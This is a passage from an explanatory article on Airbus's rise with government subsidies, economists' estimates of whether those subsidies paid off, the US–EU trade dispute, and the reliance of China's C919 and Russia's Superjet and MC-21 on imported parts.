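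*No Sir, It's an American Aircraft* (De Syon, 2021) reconstructs the deal from French archives. Airbus had concluded that only a heavy discount would win an American order. An outright sale at that price risked penalties under American anti-dumping law, which may be why Airbus offered a lease and kept the talks confidential. The French and German governments guaranteed the money. Bernard Lathière, who ran Airbus, reminded the French finance ministry that the United States made up half the world market for airliners.

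Besides changing the price, Airbus made some 200 alterations to the four aircraft before Eastern accepted them. Its suppliers arranged support inside the United States, where European makers had a bad reputation for servicing what they sold. Because the A300's weight might damage the runways at LaGuardia airport in New York, Airbus redesigned the landing gear and discreetly paid about $850,000 for the first round of runway reinforcement.

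Eastern found that the A300 used 30 per cent less fuel than its TriStars, according to Airways. On 6 April 1978 the airline ordered 23 for $778 million, with Airbus and the two governments helping to guarantee its loans. Subsidy had got the A300 into Eastern's fleet for a free trial, but the trial would not have led to an order if the aircraft had performed poorly.

The sale also depended on the A300 being partly American. Its engines were American, and about 300 American companies supplied parts, so roughly a third of the value of a $25 million aircraft came from the United States. Airbus officials pointed out that no other country contributed as much. Eastern advertised that "the largest share is American-made" and renamed the aircraft the Whisperliner. The American content helped counter members of Congress who wanted to protect Boeing and Lockheed, because blocking the A300 would also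 have hurt its American suppliers.

The A300's American engines were an awkward selling point for a project meant to reduce dependence on the United States. An airline with A300s no longer needed Boeing for that type of aircraft, but it still needed an American engine maker. A ban on engine exports would have stopped production in Toulouse until Airbus had fitted other engines. The partners accepted this dependence because developing their own engine would have added greatly to the cost of the first aircraft.

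By the end of 1979 Airbus had delivered 81 A300s to 14 airlines and had firm orders for 133. It then used the A300 as the start of a range, adding the A310, a smaller wide-body that shared many of the A300's systems. The A320, a single-aisle aircraft for about 150 passengers, took Airbus into the largest part of the market. Computers in the A320 translate the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces, a system called fly-by-wire. This let Airbus make different models handle alike, so a pilot trained on one could move easily to others in the same line. The A320 family made up 428 of the 547 aircraft Airbus delivered in the first nine months of 2026, according to ATC News' *Airbus reports Nine-Month 2026 results* (2026).

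### Market share and Boeing's troubles

Estimates of Airbus's early market share vary because people count different things. Airbus says it had 26 per cent of the market by dollar value ten years after its 1969 launch, when it sold only expensive wide-bodies. Klepper puts its share at 30 to 35 per cent around 1990, but American Compass puts it at 15 per cent in 1990. Klepper may have been counting orders, which run years ahead of deliveries. The table uses figures from American Compass up to 2022 and from Catchpole's *Boeing jet deliveries drop 14% in October* (2026) for 2026.

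| Period | Airbus | Boeing | Airbus's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | – | – | 15% (Boeing 62%, McDonnell Douglas 23%) |
| 2003 | 305 delivered | 281 delivered | 52% |
| 2022 | 661 delivered | 480 delivered | 58% |
| January–October 2026 | 621 delivered | 524 delivered | 54% |

Airbus took its first gains mostly from McDonnell Douglas, which merged with Boeing in 1997. The merger briefly gave Boeing about 70 per cent of the market, but Airbus overtook Boeing in 2003. Airbus caught up partly because it offered a full range of aircraft, above all the A320. The 737 MAX crashes played no part, since the first happened fifteen years later. Lower production costs may also have helped. American Compass cites an estimate that by the mid-1990s Airbus was building aircraft 12 to 15 per cent more cheaply than Boeing, partly because strict European labour laws had pushed it to automate.

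Boeing's troubles explain much of Airbus's later lead. After the crashes, American regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. They also stopped deliveries of the larger 787 from May 2021 to July 2022 because of assembly faults. American Compass, a think tank that generally argues against shareholder-led companies, blames managers who cared more about shareholders than engineering. It notes that Boeing spent over $30 billion buying back shares while it developed the MAX.

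In 2011 Airbus offered American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, a version of the A320 with new engines. Boeing had been planning an entirely new aircraft, but to keep American it dropped that plan and offered an updated 737, which became the MAX. Competition from Airbus put Boeing in a hurry but did not cause the MAX's design faults.

Deliveries in 2026 are a poor guide to which aircraft airlines prefer, because neither company can build fast enough. At the end of September Airbus had 9,310 aircraft on order and Boeing more than 6,300, about ten years' work for each at current rates. Boeing is short of wings for the 737, and its airliner business lost $697 million in the third quarter, according to Airways' *Boeing Reports US$697m Q3 Commercial Operating Loss as Group Generates Cash* (2026). Airbus is aiming for about 870 deliveries this year, just above its record of 863 in 2019, according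 to trend's *Airbus peilt trotz schwachem Sommer Rekordjahr an* (2026). Airbus (2026) reported "significant Pratt & Whitney engine shortages", so nearly fifty years after the Eastern order its output still depends partly on an American engine maker.

New orders are a better guide to demand. Orient Aviation's *Boeing reports 161 deliveries for three months to September 30* (2026) lists 1,105 orders for Airbus and 618 for Boeing, after cancellations, in the first nine months of 2026. Even these figures partly reflect Boeing's delays, since an airline may order from whichever company can deliver sooner.

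### The A380

Airbus built the A380, a four-engine double-decker, to take the market for the largest airliners from the Boeing 747. According to Airbus' *Expansion*, the company was certain of a "lucrative market" for it. European governments again supplied launch aid. They had good political reasons, because this was the last large part of the market in which Boeing had no European competitor, and the work would go to factories in all four partner countries.

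The commercial case for the A380 was weaker. In 2001, before it had flown, Irwin and Pavcnik forecast that it could cut the 747's share of the long-range market by up to 14 per cent, but that it would take even more from Airbus's own A330 and A340. A good part of its sales would then come from existing Airbus customers.

Boeing invested in the 787 because it expected airlines to prefer smaller aircraft that could fly direct between more pairs of cities, and they mostly did. An A380 is cheap per seat only when it is nearly full, and few routes had enough passengers to fill it every day. Airbus ended production in 2021 after delivering 251, about half of them to Emirates.

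Politicians were not solely responsible for this. Launch aid covered a minority of the development cost, and Airbus risked its own money on the same forecast. But the A300 had succeeded partly because Béteille abandoned the size and engine the governments had agreed on, even though this meant losing Britain as a partner. With the A380, by contrast, the governments' wish for a rival to the 747 and the company's optimism both favoured building the aircraft. Airbus had to repay the government loans only as it delivered aircraft, which made it less risky to act on that optimism. The governments bore part of the loss because their royalties ended when deliveries stopped.

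## Whether Airbus was worth its subsidies

Governments lost part of the money they lent for the A380, but loan repayments are a poor measure of whether Airbus deserved support, because a subsidised aircraft maker may also take profits from a foreign rival or force down the prices that airlines pay. In the 1980s economists began to study whether such gains could exceed the cost of a subsidy, and Airbus became their standard example.

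### The subsidy game

Strategic trade policy is subsidy or protection meant to shift profits from a foreign firm to a domestic one in an industry with few producers. James Brander and Barbara Spencer set out the theory in 1983 and 1985. *Is Free Trade Passé?* (Krugman 1987) illustrates it with a game in which Boeing and Airbus each decide whether to build a 150-seat airliner, in a market with room for only one maker. A firm that builds alone earns 100 on top of a normal return, but if both build, each loses 5. Both sell only to other countries, so aircraft prices matter to Europe and America only through their own firm's profit.

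| | Airbus builds | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing builds | Boeing −5, Airbus −5 | Boeing 100, Airbus 0 |
| Boeing stays out | Boeing 0, Airbus 100 | Boeing 0, Airbus 0 |

Boeing has a head start and can commit itself first. Airbus must then choose between losing 5 and earning nothing, so it stays out.

Now suppose that, before Boeing has committed itself, European governments promise Airbus 10 if it builds, whatever Boeing does. Even if both firms build, Airbus makes 10 − 5 = 5, so it will go ahead. Boeing can work this out too, and it stays out because it would lose 5 by building. Airbus then makes 110, of which 100 comes from customers and 10 from taxpayers. Net of the subsidy, Europe gains 100, at America's expense.

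A small change in the payoffs can make the subsidy a net loss for Europe. *Controversies in Trade Policy* (Bishop 2009), a set of slides for Krugman's textbook, gives an example in which Boeing has a production advantage. If both firms build, Boeing earns 5 and Airbus loses 20. With a subsidy of 25, Airbus still builds, because its loss of 20 becomes a profit of 5. But Boeing stays in the market too, since it still earns 5. European taxpayers have spent 25 to give Airbus a profit of 5, so Europe is 20 worse off. To tell which of the two games it was playing, a government would need to know Boeing's costs, which Boeing has no reason to reveal.

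Airbus's first aircraft, the A300, did not produce the outcome of the first game, because Boeing brought out the 767 in 1982 to compete with it despite the subsidies. If Europe gained, it was most likely as a buyer of airliners, which the game leaves out.

### Who gained and who paid

Measuring the effect of Airbus requires estimating what the market would have looked like without it. Baldwin and Krugman (1988), in *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft*, did this for the A300 with a simulation in which Airbus and Boeing choose each year how many aircraft to build, and their costs per aircraft fall as they build more. Baldwin and Krugman adjusted the model until it matched the real market of 1984, when airlines bought 48 aircraft of this type at about $50 million each and Airbus had 40 per cent of the sales. They then ran the model again without Airbus.

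By one estimate, the A300 cost European taxpayers about $1.5 billion in 1974 dollars, counting what the money could have earned at 5 per cent interest. Boeing had sometimes suggested $10 billion to $12 billion. European buyers saved almost $1.5 billion through lower aircraft prices, leaving Europe $37 million worse off, but the calculation is so rough that this amounts to breaking even. At 3 per cent interest Europe gained about $0.6 billion, and at 10 per cent it lost about $0.9 billion.

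Klepper's simulation covers the full range of Airbus and Boeing aircraft up to 2006. He compared the actual market with two imaginary ones, a Boeing monopoly and a market shared by two established American makers of equal size. The table shows how much better or worse off Airbus made each group, in billions of dollars. The first column is in 1974 dollars, discounted at 5 per cent, and the other two are in 1986 dollars.

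| | Baldwin and Krugman: A300 instead of a Boeing monopoly | Klepper: all models instead of a Boeing monopoly | Klepper: all models instead of two American makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus and European taxpayers together | −1.5 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| European airlines and passengers | +1.4 | +10.5 | −0.9 |
| American aircraft makers | −5.3 | −107.6 | +12.0 |
| American airlines and passengers | +2.3 | +12.6 | −1.4 |
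| Airlines and passengers elsewhere | +1.8 | +13.6 | −1.0 |
| World | −1.2 | −73.6 | +5.9 |

Airbus and the taxpayers share a row in the table because a subsidy moves money from one to the other without changing Europe's total. The transfer still matters to taxpayers. In Klepper's scenario of $20 billion in subsidies, they would have paid almost twice what European buyers saved, even with a Boeing monopoly as the alternative.

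Neither study separates the gains to airlines from the gains to passengers. How much of the saving reaches passengers depends on how hard the airlines compete, but the saving cannot be a large part of the fare. Klepper puts aircraft at no more than 20 per cent of a big airline's operating costs. Aircraft prices are 3 to 16 per cent higher in his monopoly scenario, which would add at most about 3 per cent to an airline's costs.

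Only part of Boeing's enormous loss in the middle column went to buyers. Buyers in all regions gained $36.8 billion, about a third of what the makers lost. Most of the rest was lost because aircraft were built less efficiently. Two firms that divide the market each get less practice than a single firm would, and both pay to develop competing aircraft. In Klepper's model, a monopoly is therefore better overall, at least if it doesn't matter who receives the profits. The model even implies that the world is worst off when Airbus and Boeing have about equal shares, as they roughly do now.

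In the last column, Boeing gains from the arrival of Airbus because the alternative is a second American maker as efficient as Boeing. Airbus, with its higher costs, is a weaker competitor. European buyers lose slightly, and Europe as a whole is $3.7 billion worse off.

Irwin and Pavcnik mention a third simulation, published by Damien Neven and Paul Seabright in 1995. All three studies estimated the effect of Airbus on its competitors' costs and profits and on the buyers of aircraft. Irwin and Pavcnik instead used actual prices and sales from 1969 to 1998 to estimate how airlines respond to prices. In the early 1970s, a wide-body airliner whose price rose by 1 per cent lost about 2.9 per cent of its market share. By the late 1990s it lost 7.8 per cent. Although two makers had left the market, competition had become much fiercer, partly because each remaining firm offered more models and partly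 because airlines could buy used aircraft. This fits the view that Airbus helped buyers, but it doesn't show how much of the change was due to Airbus.

### The claim that prices would have been 40 per cent higher

Defenders of the subsidies often say that airliners would cost about 40 per cent more without Airbus. The figure most probably comes from a simulation by Baldwin and Krugman, who wrote that Boeing would sell the 767 for "about 40 percent more" if it had no competitors at all. Their estimate applied only to that type of aircraft.

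They attached the figure to a version of the simulation that they thought unrealistic, because airlines in it could not put off buying until a better aircraft or a lower price came along. In the version they preferred, Boeing's price for 1984 is $69 million instead of $50 million, or 38 per cent higher, so the claim survives that correction. It depends much more heavily on what they assumed about demand. In their model a firm sets its price by the rule

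price = marginal cost ÷ (1 − s/E)

In Baldwin and Krugman's model, a firm's price is its marginal cost divided by (1 − *s*/*E*). Marginal cost is the cost of one more aircraft, adjusted for what the firm learns by building it. The firm's market share is *s*, and *E* is the percentage by which total sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent, which Baldwin and Krugman took to be 2. A monopolist, with an *s* of 1, therefore charges twice its marginal cost. With 60 per cent of the market, Boeing charges 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 1.43 times its marginal cost. For the same marginal cost, the monopoly price is 40 per cent higher than Boeing's price with a 60 per cent share.

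They had no direct estimate of *E* and regarded anything from about 1.57 to 2.5 as reasonable. If Boeing's costs and market share stay the same, the rule gives a price increase of 70 per cent when *E* is 1.57 and 27 per cent when it is 2.5. Klepper used a different demand curve and got 3 to 16 per cent. In his model, buyers become more sensitive as prices rise, which restrains the monopolist, and Boeing's costs also fall when it builds all the aircraft. The 40 per cent figure is accurate as the result of one simulation, but it isn't reliable enough to quote as a fact about airliner prices.

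### Why the answers differ

Whether Airbus was worth its subsidies depends most on what would have happened without it. If Boeing would have had a monopoly, Airbus saved airlines money. If McDonnell Douglas or Lockheed would have remained a strong competitor, airlines would have had the benefits of competition anyway, and Airbus mostly replaced one high-cost rival with another.

For wide-bodies, the monopoly is the more plausible alternative. Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas had built such similar aircraft that both lost heavily, and by the mid-1980s McDonnell Douglas was barely producing the DC-10. Catherine Mann, a World Bank economist who commented on Baldwin and Krugman's study, objected that McDonnell Douglas might have entered this market if Airbus had stayed out. That is possible, but the company would have needed a lot of money after its losses. Her objection is stronger for smaller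 airliners, because McDonnell Douglas was still selling many of them.

Klepper's estimate of a $107.6 billion loss also can't be compared directly with Baldwin and Krugman's $5.3 billion. Baldwin and Krugman studied one aircraft model and discounted everything to 1974, so at a discount rate of 5 per cent, a dollar earned in 1994 counts for less than 38 cents. Klepper covered all the models and added up several decades of revenue without discounting.

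Baldwin and Krugman partly assumed their conclusion that the A300 needed a subsidy. They rejected values of *E* below 1.57 because the A300 would then have looked like a sound commercial investment, contrary to most forecasts. At 1.57 the subsidy costs only $0.3 billion and European buyers gain almost $2 billion, but at 2.5 it costs around $2 billion and they gain about half that. So Europe may have made a very good bargain or a fairly bad one, depending on the value of *E*, which nobody had measured. Klepper had a similar difficulty. He had to assume that demand was more sensitive to price than the evidence suggested, because his model would not work otherwise.

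Both simulations also treat Boeing as unsubsidised. Richard Harris, another commentator on Baldwin and Krugman, pointed out that observers outside America would find this peculiar, given how much research and steady business Boeing got from the armed forces. If American taxpayers were helping Boeing, some of the profits that Airbus took from it also came from subsidies.

### What the studies leave out

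Heather Hazard, commenting on Klepper's study, listed things a government might want that his model ignores: technology that spreads to other firms, a trained workforce, prestige and national security. The first, known as spillovers, is the usual economic argument for supporting advanced industries. An engineer who learns to make light, strong aircraft parts may later use the skill at another company, which paid nothing to develop it. Fairchild and McGuire (2011), in *The Airbus-Boeing Dispute*, included spillovers in a game-theory model of the two governments and concluded that some launch aid is better than none. Whether both governments should provide it depends on how large the spillovers are compared with the damage to competition. As Bishop notes, such benefits are hard to measure, and they can cross borders, in which case Europe would pay for knowledge that Americans use.

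The simulations estimate commercial gains and losses, but not the value of avoiding dependence on a single supplier. A government that wants independence can therefore treat any net loss as an insurance premium. In Baldwin and Krugman's central case, the premium is close to zero. In Klepper's least favourable comparison for Europe, it is $3.7 billion, or about $110 million a year from the first A300 delivery in 1974 to 2006. That is cheap for insuring a continent's supply of new airliners, even if the chance of an American embargo on Europe was tiny.

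A second supplier is useful even if no government ever cuts off supplies. During the grounding of the 737 MAX, airlines could still order and receive A320s. If Boeing had been the only maker, they would have had to keep old aircraft flying. Economists writing before 1995 could have accounted for the risk of such an event, even though they could hardly have predicted this one.

Klepper underestimated Airbus, expecting Boeing to keep about 60 per cent of the market and Airbus to finish slightly short of breaking even by 2006. By 2003 Airbus was delivering more aircraft than Boeing. That makes Klepper's figure for Europe look too low, but a larger share doesn't prove that taxpayers recovered their money with interest. Irwin and Pavcnik said they could not judge the subsidies for entering the market without better data on costs.

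The subsidies were probably worth paying for Europe as a whole, although the purely commercial case was close and taxpayers may well have lost. The case would be weaker in an industry that already had several healthy competitors, because a subsidised newcomer would not lower prices much. Seabright noted in *National and European Champions* that Airbus's success had led many observers, particularly in France, to want the same policy for other industries.

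### The American response

In Krugman's game America never responds to the subsidy. Klepper calculated what would happen if it did. Without a response, a 20 per cent subsidy on the price of Airbus's single-aisle and long-range aircraft would raise its share of the single-aisle market from 31 to 60 per cent. But America could respond for less money, because Boeing was further down the learning curve. If Europe spent $14 billion on such subsidies, America could restore Boeing's output with a subsidy of just 3 per cent, costing about $4 billion. Airbus's profits would then rise by only $10 billion, leaving Europe $4 billion worse off. Klepper concluded that, given the threat of retaliation, Europe would do better to close Airbus.

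The United States relied on trade law rather than matching the subsidies in this way, and began in earnest after Airbus had entered the single-aisle market. When Air India cancelled an order for Boeing 757s because Airbus had offered steep discounts on the A320, the American government threatened to impose duties. The resulting agreement of 1992 capped government loans for new models and banned production subsidies, a category in which Klepper had put Germany's exchange-rate guarantee. It restricted government help with airlines' financing and made Airbus repay its loans aircraft by aircraft. It also limited the indirect support that American makers received through military work.

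Airlines seem to have paid higher prices for aircraft because of the 1992 agreement. Irwin and Pavcnik compared prices before and after it, allowing for economic growth, oil prices and the degree of competition. The final version of their study, from 2004, found that Boeing and Airbus prices were about 3.7 per cent higher after the agreement, consistent with a rise of about 5 per cent in the cost of building each aircraft. Their 2001 version had put the price increase at 3 per cent and the corresponding cost increase at 7.5 per cent. Since other things also changed after 1992, they did not claim to have isolated the effect of the agreement.

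In October 2004 the United States withdrew from the agreement and complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU filed a complaint about Boeing on the same day, and each side won the case it brought.

In the Airbus case, the WTO's judges found in 2010, and on appeal in 2011, that governments had given launch aid on better terms than a commercial lender would have offered, and that Boeing had lost sales as a result. The appeal judges rejected the more serious charge that part of the aid for the A380 was an export subsidy, which WTO rules prohibit. Governments could therefore keep lending to Airbus if they charged a market rate. In the Boeing case, decided in 2011 and 2012, the judges found that research money from NASA and the Pentagon, together with state and local tax breaks, had unfairly helped Boeing, and that Airbus had lost sales as a result.

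In 2018 the WTO's appeal judges held that the EU had still not dealt with the aid for the A380 and the newer A350, and in 2019 they held that the United States had left a Washington State tax break for Boeing in place. The WTO then allowed each side to retaliate. From October 2019 the United States put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year. The rate was 10 per cent for aircraft, later raised to 15, and 25 per cent for products such as wine, cheese and whisky. In November 2020 the EU imposed similar tariffs on about $4 billion of American goods. By then Washington State had repealed the tax break and Airbus had agreed to pay France and Spain more interest. None of the welfare studies includes what the American tariffs cost winemakers and cheese exporters, who had never received launch aid.

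The two sides suspended the tariffs in March 2021 and agreed that June to keep them suspended for five years, without settling the original dispute. They promised to lend to their aircraft makers only on market terms and to work together against unfair competition from countries such as China.

Euronews' *Senior MEP fears Airbus-Boeing dispute could reignite EU-US tensions* (2026) reported worries in the European Parliament as the deadline of 11 July 2026 approached. The EU decided to keep its own tariffs suspended. UNN's *ЄС безстроково продовжив призупинення мит у торговельній суперечці між Boeing та Airbus* (2026), a Ukrainian agency report from late June, said the extension had no end date. However, Corry's *EU extends tariff waiver on US aircraft and parts* (2026) reported in July that negotiations over its length were continuing.

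On 9 July, President Trump also decided against new tariffs on aircraft and parts after a separate investigation (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. holds off new tariffs on commercial aircraft imports*, 2026). His proclamation allowed 180 days for negotiations (Corry, *US Government imposes 180 day pause on aircraft import tariffs*, 2026), which puts the deadline in early January 2027.

A new loan has since revived the argument. Rogelberg (2026), in *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce*, reported at the end of October that America's chief trade official was pressing the EU for details of a $3.4 billion loan its lending arm had made to Airbus earlier in the year.

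## Chinese and Russian airliners and their imported parts

Airbus gave European airlines a second supplier, but it still bought engines from America. China and Russia have since built airliners that rely even more on foreign parts, and the United States has cut both countries off from some of those parts. A state that assembles its own aircraft from imported parts can remain as dependent as before, because foreign governments can withhold the parts instead of the finished aircraft.

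### How dependence moves to the parts

An aircraft needs all its parts, so the scarcest one limits production. If a factory has enough of part *i* for qᵢ aircraft, it can complete only

Q = min(q₁, q₂, …, qₙ)

A manufacturer with domestic parts for 100 aircraft but foreign engines for only 12 can complete only 12. Raising the domestic share of each aircraft's value from 50 to 90 per cent does not increase that number if the engines are still imported.

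Engines are especially hard to replace because few firms can make them and regulators approve an airliner's design as a whole. *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (于, 2026) explains that a new engine counts as a major design change under the international standards that China follows. Engineers have to recheck the loads on the structure, the airflow over the wing and the engine's compatibility with the flight controls.

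A leader may also be more tempted to withhold parts than whole aircraft. If the United States stopped selling 737s to China, Boeing would lose the full price of each plane and Airbus would take many of the orders. If it withholds engines from a Chinese airliner, American firms lose only the engine sales, and a Boeing competitor falls behind.

### What the C919 cost and who supplies it

China founded the state-owned company COMAC in 2008 and had it develop the C919, a rival to the A320 and 737. COMAC planned a first flight in 2014 and a first delivery in 2016. But according to Ezell's *COMAC* (2026), the aircraft first flew in May 2017, and the first airline received one in December 2022.

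Ezell, who wants the United States to impede COMAC, says it has received at least $72 billion in subsidies. *China's COMAC*, a 2020 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the same figure for total state-related support. CSIS found 328.5 billion yuan ($49 billion) of such support: 253.5 billion in financing from banks and other institutions, 55.5 billion in bonds, 19 billion in capital from the founding shareholders and only 0.5 billion in direct subsidies. These figures mostly ran to late 2016. CSIS added another $23 billion by assuming that COMAC had kept borrowing at the same pace until 2020.

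Most of this money is credit, and a loan that COMAC repays is a subsidy only as far as its terms are better than a commercial lender's. If state banks charged three percentage points less than the market rate on the whole 253.5 billion yuan (about $38 billion), the subsidy would be about $1.1 billion a year. If COMAC never repaid the loans, the subsidy would be the entire sum. The Jamestown Foundation notes that COMAC's accounts show losses of only $3 billion since its founding, which suggests it has used far less money than it could draw on.

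RSIS (2021), a research institute in Singapore, puts the cost of the C919 alone at over $20 billion. Ezell writes that Boeing spent more than $15 billion developing the 787, a larger and more advanced aircraft. So the C919 was expensive, but $72 billion is a poor estimate of what China paid for it.

The table shows CSIS's count of the C919's main suppliers in 2020. Joint ventures between firms in two regions count in both, so the regional counts add up to more than the total.

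| Part of the aircraft | United States | Europe | Other Asia-Pacific | China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airframe | 9 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 22 |
| Avionics (electronics for navigation, communication and control) | 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Power systems | 10 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Components | 14 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 19 |
| Materials | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| All | 48 | 26 | 6 | 14 | 82 |

Half of the 14 Chinese suppliers were joint ventures with foreign firms. Counting suppliers understates the dependence on foreign parts in one way, because it gives a maker of minor fittings the same weight as CFM International, the joint venture of America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran that makes the C919's only engine, the LEAP-1C.

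### American controls on engines and parts

The American government considered blocking engine sales to COMAC during Donald Trump's first term. It approved the licence after Trump said that the sales should continue, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's C919 commercial jet aspirations are overblown*. CSIS argued at the time that COMAC was not a serious threat to Boeing and that sanctions would only push China towards making its own parts.

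In late May 2025, during a trade dispute, the Commerce Department suspended export licences for the LEAP-1C engine. It said it was reviewing strategically significant exports to China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US suspends engine sales to Chinese planemaker Comac* (2025). The Air Current reported that the suspension also covered engines for the C909, COMAC's regional jet, and parts from the American suppliers Honeywell and Collins.

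The United States lifted the suspension in early July, after the two countries reached an agreement on rare earths, according to the German trade report *USA begrenzen Lieferungen von Flugzeugteilen an Comac*. China dominates the supply of these metals, which many industries need, including makers of protective coatings for jet engines. China had no domestic engine ready, so it seems to have used this dominance to regain access to imported ones.

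The suspension explains little of COMAC's shortfall in 2025. COMAC delivered 16 C919s that year against an original target of 75, according to Gulf Times' *Chinese planemaker COMAC strikes domestic deals for 210 C919 jets* (2026). At the target rate, a complete six-week stop would account for about nine of the 59 missing deliveries. Uncertainty about engines may have slowed production for longer than the suspension lasted, but COMAC was also struggling with the rest of its supply chain.

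The restrictions of 2026 have been more gradual. In October, The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aims to leverage US aircraft-part exports to China* carried a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that the Commerce Department was limiting the number of parts it licensed for COMAC to prevent stockpiling. If COMAC had two years' worth of parts, it could outlast a two-year ban, so the limit keeps the American threat effective. Officials had also drafted a rule that would have required licences even for hydraulic fluid.

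A country that buys finished aircraft still depends on imported spare parts. China asked for several years' worth of parts for the 200 Boeings it had agreed to buy, and according to the same report, the United States was reluctant to guarantee them.

China's three big state airlines expected 33 C919s in 2026 but had received only 12 by early December. Gulf Times attributes the shortfall partly to controls on the LEAP-1C engine. *Zhuhai Airshow Day 1* (Wu, 2026) counts 13 and describes a roughly two-month pause in deliveries that ended in late November. COMAC once planned to build 150 a year by 2028.

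### Captive customers and foreign certificates

COMAC cannot build as many aircraft as its customers will take, whereas Airbus had unsold aircraft standing in Toulouse in 1976. Of the 43 C919s COMAC had delivered by the end of September 2026, 42 went to the three state airlines, according to Global Times' *C919's average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320's level* (2026). On 7 December COMAC announced firm orders for another 210, all from Chinese airlines and leasing companies. At the 2025 rate of about 16 a year, these would take 13 years to build, while Airbus delivers 16 A320-family aircraft in about ten days.

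Guaranteed buyers let a new maker gain practice without first winning over sceptical airlines. But their orders are weak evidence of the aircraft's quality, since RSIS thinks it highly likely that the Chinese government pressed airlines to buy. Earlier order totals were also inflated. CSIS could confirm only 148 of the 1,065 orders that COMAC had announced by 2020. How much airlines fly the aircraft is better evidence, and the C919's figures are respectable for a new type. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reports that each C919 averaged 3.2 flights a day in the first nine months of 2026, against 3.7 for an A320.

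To sell widely abroad, COMAC needs safety certificates from the American or European regulator, because many other countries rely on their judgement. European test pilots had begun flying the C919 in Shanghai by January 2026. By July they had found "no major hardware risks", according to two sources (Chen, 2026, *EU test pilots find 'no major hardware risks' with China's C919 jet*). The flights are part of the third of four steps, and COMAC still had no Western certificate in December. An executive at the owner of Malaysia Airlines said that certification would improve the C919's chances (Chen, 2026, *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred*).

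A regulator can withhold a certificate for political reasons and cite safety, and outsiders would struggle to tell. There is no good evidence that European regulators are doing this, and checking a first large airliner from an inexperienced maker would take years in any case. But China may be applying pressure. NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) relays a claim that Airbus deliveries in China were late because Europe was slow to approve the C919.

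A Chinese state-owned company is developing the CJ-1000A engine to replace the imported LEAP-1C. It has passed most of its certification tests, according to 于, and could receive its Chinese certificate in 2027 or 2028. Test flights on the C919 would follow. COMAC originally hoped to have the engine in service in 2020, but analysts quoted in *Auf Luftfahrtschau in Zhuhai wird Neues zum C919-Triebwerk erwartet* expect it between 2028 and 2030 at the earliest. Its developers are aiming for 7 per cent lower fuel consumption than the LEAP-1C, but how much fuel it uses in service and how often it needs repair will only be known once airlines fly it.

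Fitting the C919 with a Chinese engine could make it harder to export. European approval of the C919 with LEAP engines would not automatically cover a version with Chinese ones, and foreign airlines would have to trust a new engine maker for spares and repairs. CAPA's *What's behind COMAC's slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* describes self-reliance and success abroad as ambitions that may conflict. COMAC could offer a choice of two engines, as Airbus does on the A320, but it would then have to certify and support two versions.

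### Russia's Superjet and MC-21

Russia also began by buying Western parts. The Superjet, a regional jet for about 100 passengers, entered service in 2011 with engines from a joint venture between Safran and the Russian firm Saturn. Its Western systems helped it obtain a European certificate and a few foreign customers, but also gave the United States a say in who could buy it. In 2018 two Iranian airlines agreed to take 40 Superjets. American parts made up more than a tenth of the aircraft's value, so the sale needed an American licence, which Washington refused.

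The MC-21 is larger, with up to 211 seats, and competes with the A320 and 737. Its designers chose Pratt & Whitney engines and a composite wing of carbon fibre set in resin. A composite wing can be longer and thinner than a metal one of the same weight, which saves fuel. In 2018 the United States restricted exports to the Russian firms making the composite parts, and their American and Japanese suppliers stopped deliveries. Russian companies developed substitutes, and an MC-21 with a wing of Russian materials flew at the end of 2021.

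Russia was better prepared for the loss of the engines because it had been developing its own, the PD-14, which first flew on an MC-21 in December 2020. A year later the Russian regulator certified the MC-21 version with American engines, and the first deliveries were due in 2022.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments banned exports of aircraft and parts to Russia, and the European regulator suspended the Superjet's certificate. The PD-14 could replace the MC-21's American engine, but engineers also had to replace about 80 other imported systems on the aircraft. On the Superjet, they had to replace about 40 systems as well as the engine. The redesigned Superjet first flew with its new Russian engine, the PD-8, in March 2025, but no airline had received one by the end of that year.

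The redesign also added almost six tonnes to the MC-21 and cut its range from about 5,100 kilometres to 3,830, according to figures published in Russia in 2024. At that range, the plane could no longer fly nonstop from Moscow to Irkutsk, the city some 4,200 kilometres away where it is built.

This will not matter on the MC-21's first routes. Aeroflot, Russia's largest airline, plans to start with short flights such as Moscow to St Petersburg, according to Сухоруков in *Где будут летать МС-21, как назовут первый, как поддержат эксплуатантов*. The government has promised to support operators so that passengers do not bear the extra costs, which implies that it expects the aircraft to be expensive to run.

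In 2022 the Russian government planned to deliver six MC-21s in 2024. The regulator now expects to certify the aircraft in mid-2027, according to РИА Новости's *Росавиация назвала сроки сертификации самолета МС-21* (2026). *МС-21 для "Аэрофлота"* (Белкин, 2026) reports that Aeroflot has ordered 108 and expects the first between September and December 2027. Dexter, in *Пока полетаем на Airbus A320 и Boeing 737* (2026), thinks scheduled flights will probably begin in 2028.

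Even these dates look optimistic. In July 2026 Sergei Chemezov, the head of Rostec, the state corporation behind the MC-21, said the aircraft's certification flights were nearing their end (Балакирев (2026), *Чемезов раскрыл, когда начнутся поставки самолетов МС-21 "Аэрофлоту"*). But in November Rostec said the aircraft had completed just over 60 per cent of them (Коммерсантъ (2026), *Самолет МС-21 выполнил более 60% полетов по программе сертификации*).

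Russian airlines have kept their Airbuses and Boeings flying, partly with parts bought through third countries. An embargo on spare parts takes effect more slowly and is easier to evade than one on engines for new aircraft, because airlines can take parts from grounded aircraft and middlemen can smuggle small items. Aircraft factories need a steady supply of new engines and have fewer ways to get around a ban.

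### Buying parts or replacing them

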